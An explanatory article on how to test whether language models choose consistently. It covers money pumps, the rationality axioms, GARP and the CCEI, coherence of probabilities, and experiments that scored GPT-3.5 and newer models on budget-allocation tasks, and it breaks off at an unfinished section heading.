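# Testing AI systems for consistent choice: what a benchmark of decision rationality should measure

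## What it means for an AI system to choose consistently

In economics and psychology, a chooser is consistent if its choices could all have come from one stable set of preferences. Researchers have tested people for this consistency for decades, mostly by giving them small budgets to spend and gambles to accept or refuse. They now run the same tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because people have begun to let these models buy, book and invest for them.

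Suppose an importer lets a model book her freight. Carrier A delivers in five days and damages 3% of parcels, carrier B takes six days and damages 2%, and carrier C takes seven days and damages 1%. The model ignores a one-point difference in damage rates and chooses the faster carrier, so it prefers A to B and B to C. It does count a two-point difference, so it prefers C to A. A broker charges $20 for each change of booking. The model starts with A and pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A. The importer has now spent $60 to return to her original booking, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

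Philosophers call this a money pump. The amounts here match those in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where a dean gets $60 from a new professor by swapping three job contracts. The simple version has a flaw, as Gustafsson points out. A model told about all three offers in advance would stop at C, because moving to B leads to paying for A again. He therefore puts the fee first. The first offer is to pay a small fee and keep A for good. If the model refuses, it is offered a swap of A for B, and if it refuses that, a final swap of A for C. Working backwards, the model would take C at the last step, so its second choice is between B and C, and it would take B. Its first choice is therefore between B and keeping A for a small fee, and it pays the fee. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

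### Preferences, gambles and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Many economists instead treat a preference as just a pattern in what someone chooses. This second definition suits tests on language models, since a tester can record a model's choices without settling whether it wants anything.

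A utility function gives each option a number such that the chooser always takes the option with the highest number. Choices are rationalizable if some utility function could have produced them. The freight model's choices are not rationalizable because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

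EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Gambles can also be used to measure how far apart options lie in a person's preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She finds Bangkok for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4.

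Maximizing expected utility is different from maximizing expected money. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tests with a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average. But someone whose utility is the square root of the money she gets is consistent in taking the $5, because it gives her a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble gives her an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1.

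### The axioms

A choice axiom is a rule that a set of choices must obey to count as consistent. Six axioms matter most for testing models.

- Completeness: given any two options, the chooser ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. A shopper breaks this rule if she has no preference between an apple and an orange, and still has none when the apple gets a penny cheaper. Had they been exactly equal, the penny would have settled it.
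- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gustafsson's coffee drinker wants less sugar whenever she can't taste the difference, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. She can taste the difference between one and three, though, and there she prefers three.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
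- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. If you would rather have a concert ticket than a dinner voucher, you would also rather have a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of the concert than one with a 10% chance of the dinner, when every losing ticket wins the same mug.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): adding an option to the menu does not change the relative preference between the options already there. As the writer George Szpiro tells the story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser chose lemon tart over apple pie, heard that there was also ice cream, and said that in that case he would have the apple pie.
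- Dominance: if one option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in one, the chooser takes it. Two shops sell the same kettle with the same guarantee, and one charges less.

Independence and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) are easy to confuse but largely unrelated, since the first concerns mixing gambles and the second concerns adding or removing options. Representation theorems link such rules to utility functions. For choices about how to spend a budget, the exact condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

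The completeness and dominance rules need care when the chooser is a model. Completeness holds almost automatically if a test forces the model to answer A or B, so Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the term for the share of the model's probability that falls on the permitted answers. Dominance depends on what counts as better. Their test treats an investment as dominant if it has a higher expected return and a smaller spread of returns, but they concede that a consistent risk-seeker might prefer the other one.

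### How a language model produces a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. When a tester asks it to choose between options A and B by replying with a single letter, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, so it may answer differently if asked again. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread across tokens. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). If A scores one point above B and they are the only possible tokens, the model answers A 62% of the time at temperature 2, 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and almost always at temperatures close to zero.

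Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically the same as a random utility model, in which each choice maximizes a utility that varies from one occasion to the next. Economists have used such models for people since the 1970s. In a test, this randomness can look like inconsistency. If three options have fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0, and we ask about each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle about 13% of the time at temperature 1 and about 3% of the time at temperature 0.5.

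Changing the order of the options can shift a model's scores. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the menu. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models judged pairs of persuaders shown in random order. Twelve picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

A model's choices can be evenly spread across positions even when the order of the options affects its answers. It could take the first slot on some questions and the second slot on an equal number of others, whatever stood there, and its total would be exactly half. *Bits or permutations* (2026) shows that if every option appears equally often in every position, the overall skew towards particular letters equals the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, multiplied by the skew among those questions. If the skew among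 those questions is near zero, the overall skew will be too, even when many answers change with the order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports an example from a test of social bias in which the model could decline to answer. Scoring the items in a single fixed rotation of the options, instead of averaging over all three rotations, misstated the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of the items flipped between an answer and a refusal when only the order of the options changed.

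The order in which options appear probably affects a model's choice most when the choice is close. *Bits or permutations* cites a conjecture to this effect from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka. It also cites Tamba, who tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A test with only lopsided choices may therefore make a model look more consistent than a test with near-ties would.

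Wording can have the same effect as order. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests generating the formal problem first, describing it in several ways, and counting any clash between the answers as a violation. He would also keep the model in one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

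In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are random draws too, so the final letter depends on which steps the model happened to write. Buchanan and Foster tested only models that do not reason first, using one-token answers at a fixed temperature. Several leading models no longer allow that protocol. Anthropic keeps reasoning permanently on in Claude Fable 5.2 and instructs developers to omit temperature from their requests. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, reasoning can't be switched off in that model either, though an "effort" setting controls its depth. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also can't run without reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and when reasoning is on, developers can't set temperature or request token probabilities. A tester has to ask such models the same question many times and count the answers.

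### Consistent, good and human-like

Benchmarks often use a single score for whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, whether they are good choices, and whether people would choose the same way. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other two.

An AI system can choose consistently and still choose badly, as a freight model would if it always booked the carrier with the most damaged parcels. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, describes a character called Peter who prefers a side of mouse droppings to carrots. On the standard account, that preference is not irrational by itself, but it becomes irrational if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Andrews writes that a model that satisfies every axiom has well-defined beliefs and values, but that "both could be terrible".

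A test that marks a model down for taking a guaranteed $5 over a 10% chance of $100 checks for a particular attitude to risk, though it can look like a test of rationality. That attitude might suit a firm placing thousands of small bets but not a pensioner.

Consistency also differs from likeness to people, because people break the axioms. A simulated survey respondent should therefore contradict itself sometimes, but a purchasing agent that reproduced every human lapse would do its job badly. Tak and colleagues describe a tension between these two uses. When they prompted a model to act out fear, it almost stopped gambling across the whole range of odds and prizes they tried. Fear makes people more cautious too, but they normally still take the size of the prize into account. The model's refusals pass as consistent because a very risk-averse utility function could have produced them, but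 they were unlike human choices and gave up money.

### Why anyone tests for consistency

Consistency matters most immediately because people delegate decisions to AI systems. Someone who delegates a decision cannot specify in advance what she wants in every case, as Buchanan and Foster note, so the model's defaults determine whatever her instructions don't cover. If those defaults shift with the order in which a website lists its funds, whoever arranged the list influences how her savings are invested.

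Another reason to want consistency is that inconsistent choices can be exploited. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues, who built money pumps and Dutch books (combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens) against language models. Gustafsson says that his argument concerns the structure of preferences and does not assume that anyone will ever meet a money pump. Exploitation seems a more practical worry with software, since a counterparty can make the same offer to the same model thousands of times at little cost.

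Consistency also makes a system easier to predict. If a utility function fits the choices a model has already made, a tester can use it to forecast choices the model has not yet faced. The forecast will be somewhat imprecise, because many functions can fit the same few choices. No utility function fits the freight model's choices, so a tester who knew that it prefers A to B and B to C would guess wrongly about A and C. Consistency is also easy to test, because testers can invent the problems and compare the answers with one another, without an answer key.

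Besides the choice axioms, researchers test value monotonicity, which means that a chooser picks an option at least as often when the option becomes more valuable. If carrier B cuts its damage rate from 2% to 1.5% and then to 1%, the model should book B at least as often after each cut. A dominance check may not reveal whether a model does this. In Buchanan and Foster's version, a model earns full marks on a pair even if it gives the better investment a 51% chance and the worse one 49%.

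The remaining family concerns probability weighting, which means treating a stated probability as if it were larger or smaller when valuing a gamble. Someone who treats a 1% risk of losing a shipment as if it were 5% will pay too much for insurance. She may still do so every time and rank all the policies on offer in a transitive order.

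## Theorems that turn a set of answers into a test

A tester who checks the axioms one at a time can't be sure of having checked enough, because a model might rank every trio of options transitively and still contradict itself in a way that nobody tested. Each representation theorem solves this problem by giving a condition that a set of answers meets if and only if some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both could have produced them. Such answers are called rationalizable, and the tester needs to check only that condition to find out whether a model's answers qualify.

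Andrews picks three such theorems for evaluating language models. The first covers stated probabilities, the second covers spending, and the third covers both together. All three apply to a finite list of answers, but older theorems often don't. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms concern preferences over every conceivable comparison, and no finite list of answers can violate certain classical axioms, such as continuity.

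### Probabilities and sure losses

Suppose a model puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and of no rain at 0.5. Suppose also that each number is the price in dollars at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she hands back $1 and keeps 10 cents whether or not it rains. She staked two units, so her guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit.

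Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from such Dutch books exactly when it fits a genuine probability distribution. Andrews turns his theorem into a score. For events E₁, E₂ and so on, the bettor chooses a stake b for each event, positive if she buys tickets and negative if she sells them. Her profit in a given state of the world is

profit = b₁ × (h₁ − p₁) + b₂ × (h₂ − p₂) + …

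where p is the model's stated probability and h is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score, L, is the largest profit she can guarantee in the worst state when the sizes of her stakes add up to at most 1. In the weather example she sets both stakes at −0.5. If it rains she makes −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and if it stays dry she makes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. No other stakes do better. L also has a second meaning, which follows from the mathematics of such problems: it is the smallest margin within which every answer can move to make the whole set coherent. Here the nearest coherent answers are 0.55 and 0.45.

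Finding L means solving a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, and it catches contradictions that simpler checks miss. Suppose one of three teams, A, B and C, will win a cup. A model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of "A or B wins", "B or C wins" and "A or C wins". Any two of these answers are consistent with each other. But exactly two of the three statements will be true whoever wins, so the probabilities should add up to 2, not 1.8. A bettor who buys all three tickets pays $1.80 and collects $2.

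The program has to consider every combination of events that could occur. Twenty logically unrelated events have more than a million combinations, so in practice a tester would ask about small batches or closely related events.

Coherent probabilities can still be bad forecasts, such as a 90% chance of rain in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10% chance of none. Andrews adds that a forecaster's probabilities can also match the observed frequencies on many events and still be incoherent. Unlike accuracy, L can be measured without knowing what happened.

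### Spending a budget

A shopper has $10. On Monday rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. Each basket costs $10 on the day she buys it but would have cost $8 on the other day. She could have bought Tuesday's basket for less on Monday, so her choice that day implies she likes Monday's basket better. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday implies she likes Tuesday's basket better, and no utility function can give each basket a higher number than the other.

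The general rule, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), uses two kinds of comparison. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, her purchase reveals that x is at least as good as y for her. If y would have left her with money to spare, x is strictly better, assuming she always prefers more to less, because she could have bought y and something extra. Comparisons can also be chained, so if x is revealed to be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. GARP forbids contradictions among these comparisons. If her purchases reveal, directly or through a chain, that x is at least as good as y, then x must not have cost less than her budget when she chose y.

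The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the exact condition for a utility function to exist. In the form that Andrews gives, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if we can find a number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

Here u is the utility of the basket and λ is the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. For the shopper above, Tuesday's utility minus Monday's can be at most λ × (8 − 10), which is negative. Monday's minus Tuesday's must also be negative, which is impossible because each difference is the negative of the other.

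A second shopper buys more of whichever food is cheaper that day. On Monday she gets 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, and on Tuesday 2 of rice and 6 of beans. Each basket would have cost $14 on the other day, so her purchases never contradict each other, and Afriat's method gives a utility function that fits them. A basket's utility is the lower of its Monday cost and its Tuesday cost. Monday's basket scores 10, and nothing else she could have afforded that day scores higher.

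### Grading a failure

GARP is pass or fail, and one slip in a thousand purchases is enough to fail it. Researchers therefore usually report a graded score, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). To compute it, the tester multiplies every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1 when deciding which baskets the shopper could have afforded. Fewer baskets then count as affordable, so there are fewer comparisons that could contradict each other. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction is left. The first shopper's CCEI is 0.8, because when her budgets shrink to $8, the basket she didn't choose costs exactly $8 each time, and neither purchase reveals a strict preference.

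The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose that rice and beans both cost $1 a kilo, and a shopper spends $10 on 5 kilos of each. The next day beans fall to 50 cents, and she spends $10 on 10 kilos of rice and no beans. On the first day she could have bought that much rice for exactly $10, so her choice implies that the mixed basket is at least as good for her. On the second day the mixed basket cost only $7.50, so her choice implies that the rice is strictly better, which contradicts the first choice. But shrinking the budgets even slightly makes the rice unaffordable on the first day and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

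Andrews proves that a tester can avoid the problem by drawing the prices at random from a continuous range, since the chance of an exact tie is then zero. Rounding the prices to whole dollars would make ties possible again. The proof assumes that the model spends its whole budget, that incomes are fixed or don't depend on the prices, and that each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. Because of the last assumption, a tester should put each budget in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier purchases.

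Interpreting the CCEI is a harder problem. Many studies treat a CCEI of 0.8 as showing that someone wastes 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal she could have reached for less money. That goal can't be a level of utility, because no utility function fits her choices. The CCEI also doesn't measure how much she could have saved on the same baskets. In his example, a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 spends $1 on each of two occasions. If she had bought each basket at the other occasion's prices, she would have paid $1.30 in total instead of $2, a saving of 35%.

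Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index as a measure of cost efficiency, and Echenique recommends their wording. A CCEI of 0.8 then means that, under some utility function, she could have saved at most 20% on any purchase and still gotten the same utility, and that no utility function gives a lower maximum. The 20% therefore describes her worst purchase rather than her spending as a whole. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a related measure that adds up the overspending on all purchases and divides it by total expenditure.

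The CCEI can also rank choosers badly because it depends on the worst case. Echenique describes two consumers who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. Anyone testing a language model would want to tell these cases apart, since occasional odd answers and constant switching call for different fixes. Extra purchases can also lower the score but never raise it, so comparing two models is fair only if they faced the same budgets.

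The main alternative comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They ask how much money a trader could extract. The trader buys each of the first shopper's baskets for $8 on the day when it is cheap and sells it to her for $10 on the day when she wants it. He makes $4 on her total spending of $20, so her money-pump index is 20%. For a longer cycle of purchases the formula is

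money-pump index = total of (cost of each basket − cost of the next basket in the cycle, at the same prices) ÷ total spending.

This index counts every gap in the cycle, while the CCEI depends only on the smallest one. The shopper who bought 10 kilos of rice has a CCEI of 1 but a money-pump index of 12.5%. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases whose CCEI is also 1, and by adjusting the prices they can bring its money-pump index as close to 100% as they like.

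Money-pump indices have their own drawbacks. Each cycle has its own index, and 26 purchases allow more than 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) show that the mean and median over all of a shopper's cycles are too hard to compute for large datasets. They propose using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly. The index can also change sharply after a tiny change in purchases. If the rice buyer had taken 9.99 kilos of rice and 0.02 of beans, her basket would have been just over her first-day budget, and her index would have dropped from 12.5% to zero. Andrews dislikes this because he wants to use the scores in training as well as in evaluation, and training works better with a penalty that changes smoothly. Money-pump indices also don't solve the problem of ranking unstable choosers, as Echenique acknowledges. He advises reporting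 several measures together, which takes almost no extra work once a tester has the data.

### Beliefs and preferences together

A model could state coherent probabilities and spend its budgets consistently without basing its spending on those probabilities. Testing for this requires choices whose results depend on uncertain events. The tester offers claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as "it rains tomorrow", and sets a price for each. The model decides how many of each claim to buy with its budget.

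In the standard theory, subjective expected utility, a chooser has her own probability μ for each state and a utility function u for money. She buys the affordable holdings that maximize the sum of μ × u(payoff) over the states. The tester sees only the prices and the holdings. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the exact condition under which some μ and some concave u could explain those holdings. Concavity means that an extra dollar is never worth more to the chooser when she has more money.

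Suppose that on Monday a claim on dry weather costs $1 and a claim on wet weather costs $2. An investor with $6 buys two of each. On Tuesday both claims cost $1, and she spends $8 on eight dry claims and no wet ones. The numbers come from Echenique and Saito's example. Her choices satisfy GARP, because Tuesday's holdings would have cost $8 on Monday, when she had only $6. Yet they don't fit subjective expected utility. If her utility function is smooth, buying equal amounts on Monday, when wet claims cost twice as much, means that she thinks wet weather is twice as likely as dry. She should then have bought more wet claims than dry ones on Tuesday, when the prices were equal.

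The general condition rests on the same reasoning. When an investor has chosen the best holdings, with some of every claim, the following is true of each state:

μ × u′(payoff) = λ × price

where u′ is the utility of one more dollar of payoff and λ is the utility of one more dollar of budget. The tester can't observe μ, u′ or λ. But we can compare a larger payoff with a smaller one, and concavity means that u′ is no higher at the larger payoff. If we pick several such pairs so that every state and every purchase appears equally often on the larger side and on the smaller side, all the μ's and λ's cancel when we multiply the equations together. Only the prices remain. Once likelihoods and budgets have cancelled out in this way, an investor can't have bought more where it cost more.

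Echenique and Saito call the formal version the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. It applies to any sequence of pairs of payoffs in which

1. the first payoff in each pair is larger than the second,
2. each state appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second,
3. each purchase appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second.

In every such sequence, each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the first payoff divided by the price of the second. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1. In the example, one pair is Tuesday's eight dry claims and Monday's two, and the other is Monday's two wet claims and Tuesday's none. The price ratios are 1/1 and 2/1, so their product is 2 and the investor fails the test.

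Her failure doesn't prove that her beliefs changed overnight. Echenique and Saito show that someone who thought rain and dry weather equally likely on both days could have made these purchases if she ranked gambles in a way that violates expected utility. Other investors fail because money is worth more to them in one state than in another, as it might be to a farmer in a drought. The paper gives a weaker condition for them. Some people who dislike unknown odds also fail, though many would call their caution reasonable.

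Andrews grades these failures much as the CCEI grades failures of GARP. A pair of payoffs counts only if the larger one, multiplied by a factor e, still exceeds the smaller. His score, E, is the largest e at which the data pass. For the investor above, E is 0.25, because the violation disappears only when the comparison between eight claims and two no longer counts. Unlike the CCEI, E equals 1 if and only if the condition holds, even when there are ties. But E ignores the size of the price mismatch. If the product of the price ratios had been 200 instead of 2, with the same holdings, E would still be 0.25.

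As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no test of this kind on a language model's choices. The portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster comes fairly close, but its models choose between ready-made investments and never divide money between states, so their choices can't reveal their beliefs about those states.

### What a pass proves

If a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of those purchases can show that it wasn't maximizing a utility function, because some utility function would have produced exactly those purchases. The same is true of L for probabilities and of SARSEU for expected utility.

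But a shopper who passes the test can fail it after one more purchase. Suppose the shopper who bought more of whatever was cheap returns on Wednesday, when rice and beans both cost $1, and spends $9 on 9 kilos of rice. Monday's basket would have cost $8 on Wednesday, and Wednesday's would have cost $9 on Monday, when she had $10. She now fails, which could not have been predicted from her first two purchases.

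A pass in one setting is also weak evidence of how a model will choose in another. A model can satisfy GARP both when it buys groceries and when it fills a retirement account, but have a different attitude to risk in each. Buchanan and Foster point out that people's risk preferences differ across domains too.

A model can even pass without weighing its options. One that always spends half its budget on each of two goods, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP on every possible set of budgets, because that split maximizes a Cobb–Douglas utility function.

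### Could a random chooser pass?

A pass means little if almost anyone would have passed. A test's power is the chance that it catches an inconsistent chooser, and the usual way to estimate it comes from Bronars (1987), *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) explain in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that the tester simulates choosers who spend each budget at random, with every way of spending it equally likely, and counts how many violate GARP.

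With the Monday and Tuesday budgets for rice and beans, a violation requires each day's basket to be affordable on the other day. This is true of a third of each day's possible baskets, so a random chooser fails only one time in nine, and a pass is weak evidence that a model chooses consistently. If only income had differed between the two days, the power would have been zero, because the smaller budget would lie entirely inside the larger one.

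Using more budgets makes the test better at detecting random choice. Andreoni and colleagues compare two experiments, one on sharing money with another person and one on trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Simulated random choosers violate GARP 75% of the time on the first experiment's budgets and 91% of the time on the second's, while the real participants violated it much less often. The random choosers' average CCEI is 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second, so a score of 0.88 in the first is no better than the random average. If the pass mark is a CCEI of 0.95, only 59% of random choosers fail in the first experiment, compared with 80% in the second.

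Real choosers are rarely random in this way, and a test that catches random choosers may miss real ones. Echenique gives an example with three goods and two designs. In each design, one good is cheap in the first round and another is cheap in the second. The designs differ only in which good is cheap in the second round. Simulations with random choosers don't distinguish the two designs. But a consumer who spends 98% of her money on the second good in one round, and 98% on the third in the next, gets a CCEI of about 0.2 in one design and commits no violation in the other.

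A tester can miss position bias in the same way. Suppose a model spends 70% of its $10 on whichever good the question lists first. If the question lists the more expensive good first on both days, the model buys 3 kilos of rice and 3.5 of beans on Monday, then 3.5 of rice and 3 of beans on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $9.50 on the other day, so the model fails, with a CCEI of 0.95. If the question lists the cheaper good first, the model passes with a CCEI of 1. A tester who simulated this habit beforehand would know to ask each question in both orders.

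Economists have proposed several other comparisons. Andreoni and colleagues build artificial choosers by taking each choice from a randomly picked real participant. When the real choices sit far from where the budgets cross, these artificial choosers show that the test has little power, which purely random choosers would hide. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) simulates people who allocate only part of their spending at random, to show how power changes as the random part grows. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof by presuming that a consumer chooses at random until her choices provide strong evidence that she comes close to maximizing utility. That presumption seems right for a language model that will manage someone's money.

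### Can some utility function always be fitted?

Critics sometimes object that tests like these are empty because any behaviour fits some utility function. The first shopper, for example, might regard Monday's rice and Tuesday's rice as different goods, and like each basket best on the day she bought it. Echenique grants that preferences can account for any data if they can change enough from one choice to the next.

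The objection works only if we may redescribe the options after seeing the choices. The theorems don't allow this, because they apply to a fixed list of goods and require one utility function over that list. GARP can rule out choices when three conditions hold: the tester has settled in advance what counts as the same good, more of a good counts as better, and the budgets overlap so that some choices would conflict. Without the second condition, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything. Without the third, the critics are right about that test, and the tester could have found this out with a power calculation before asking any questions. When all three conditions hold, no utility function fits the first shopper's purchases.

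Redescribing the goods is sometimes fair, since she might have bought fewer beans on Tuesday because she still had some left from Monday. Andreoni and colleagues mention an experiment by Sippel that dealt with this by having participants consume everything they chose before the session ended. With a language model, the tester can start each purchase in a new conversation, so that nothing carries over from earlier purchases. If the model's choices are still inconsistent, we could still say it has preferences by treating the goods in each conversation as new. But the person relying on the model couldn't use that kind of utility function to predict what it will buy next.

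## Dividing a budget: allocation experiments with people and models

Researchers usually test GARP on people by having them divide small budgets between two uncertain payoffs. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, recruited 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, and showed each a line on a screen. Each point on the line represented a way to divide tokens between two accounts, x and y. After a participant clicked on a point, the computer picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted.

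Suppose the line runs from 100 tokens in x to 50 tokens in y. A participant can put everything in x and get either 100 tokens or nothing. She can also put 33 tokens in each account and get 33 whatever happens. If the accounts are equally likely to pay out, the risky choice averages 50 tokens, so she gives up about 17 on average by playing safe. Each participant faced 50 random lines with different slopes, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round at 50 cents a token. The lines crossed often, which gave people many chances to contradict themselves.

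Most participants were close to perfectly consistent, but in very different ways. One always bought nearly equal amounts of both accounts. Another spent nearly the same amount of money on each, which fits a logarithmic utility function. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would always buy only the cheaper account when both were equally likely to pay out, but no participant did this. One bought only the cheaper account when the prices were far apart and made safe choices when they were close.

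In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) put the average CCEI in human experiments of this kind between 0.881 and 0.980. According to *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of the 154 people in a similar experiment with 50 budgets satisfied GARP exactly and so had a perfect CCEI.

The scores also seem to be related to outcomes outside the laboratory. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 budgets to 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Richer, better educated and younger people were more consistent. Among people with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This gap hardly changed with further controls, and the researchers interpreted it as a sign of a general ability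 to make decisions. The finding is a correlation, but it explains why economists take the CCEI seriously as a measure of people.

### GPT-3.5 and the price tags

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the same kind of task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. It is long out of date, but later studies copied the design. In each round the model divided 100 points between two goods whose exchange rates changed from round to round, and 25 rounds produced one score. There were four versions:

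- Risk: two accounts, of which only one pays.
- Time: money today and money in a month.
- Social preference: money for the chooser and money for a stranger.
- Food: meat and tomatoes.

The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all, and recruited 347 Americans for a parallel experiment. They also presented the budgets to the model in two other ways. One reversed the price quote, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The other replaced the free choice with a list of 11 options from the budget line. The average CCEIs were as follows.

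| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, reversed price quote | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the original format, the model scored higher than people in every domain, though by no more than 0.036. Between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs satisfied GARP exactly. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the 100 runs are repeated tests of one chooser, so they don't show how other models would do.

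The model's scores dropped sharply when the price quote was reversed, even though the reversal doesn't change what the model can buy. The model also nearly stopped responding to prices. In the original format, the correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought was below −0.95 in every domain. With the reversed quote, it was −0.05 for risk and +0.27 for social preference, so in the social task the model tended to buy more of the more expensive good. People's scores also fell under both changes, at least for risk and time, but by less.

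Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text. They suggest it drew on "50-50 split" in unfamiliar allocation problems and on "all or nothing" when choosing from a list, where it tended to pick the first or last option. Neither habit alone can explain the low scores, because a model that always split its points evenly would score 1, as would one that always put everything on the same good. To score 0.70, the model must have switched between habits or chosen partly at random.

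Scores stayed about the same at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, although the researchers excluded unusable answers, which made up to 9.8% of responses. Telling the model to act as a woman, a child or a college graduate made no difference either.

### What later models did

Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks on four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both. Two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994 and were about as consistent as people.

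Presentation again affected some models more than others. With a list of 21 options, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still scored at least 0.994, while Llama dropped to 0.853 in the risk task and Qwen to 0.902. This helps interpret the older result. The larger models' scores show that a list of this kind doesn't force low scores, even though it leaves out most of the budget line and might make a consistent chooser settle for an option that looks like a violation. Most of the small models' drop therefore probably comes from the models themselves.

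Putting all 25 budgets into one prompt lowered the small models' scores more. Qwen's score fell from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk task, and Llama's fell from 0.968 to 0.756 in the social task. In the normal procedure, each budget came as a separate message, with the earlier rounds still visible. People take the test this way too, but it lets a model copy its own earlier answers. A high score therefore shows that the model can stick to a pattern it has started, but not that it would choose the same way in two separate conversations. A customer who opens a new chat every week needs the model to be consistent across conversations.

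None of the studies in this section tested a model released after spring 2025. By then, the larger models already scored at the top of the scale, so we would probably learn little from rerunning the same experiments on today's leading models.

### Do roles make a model less consistent?

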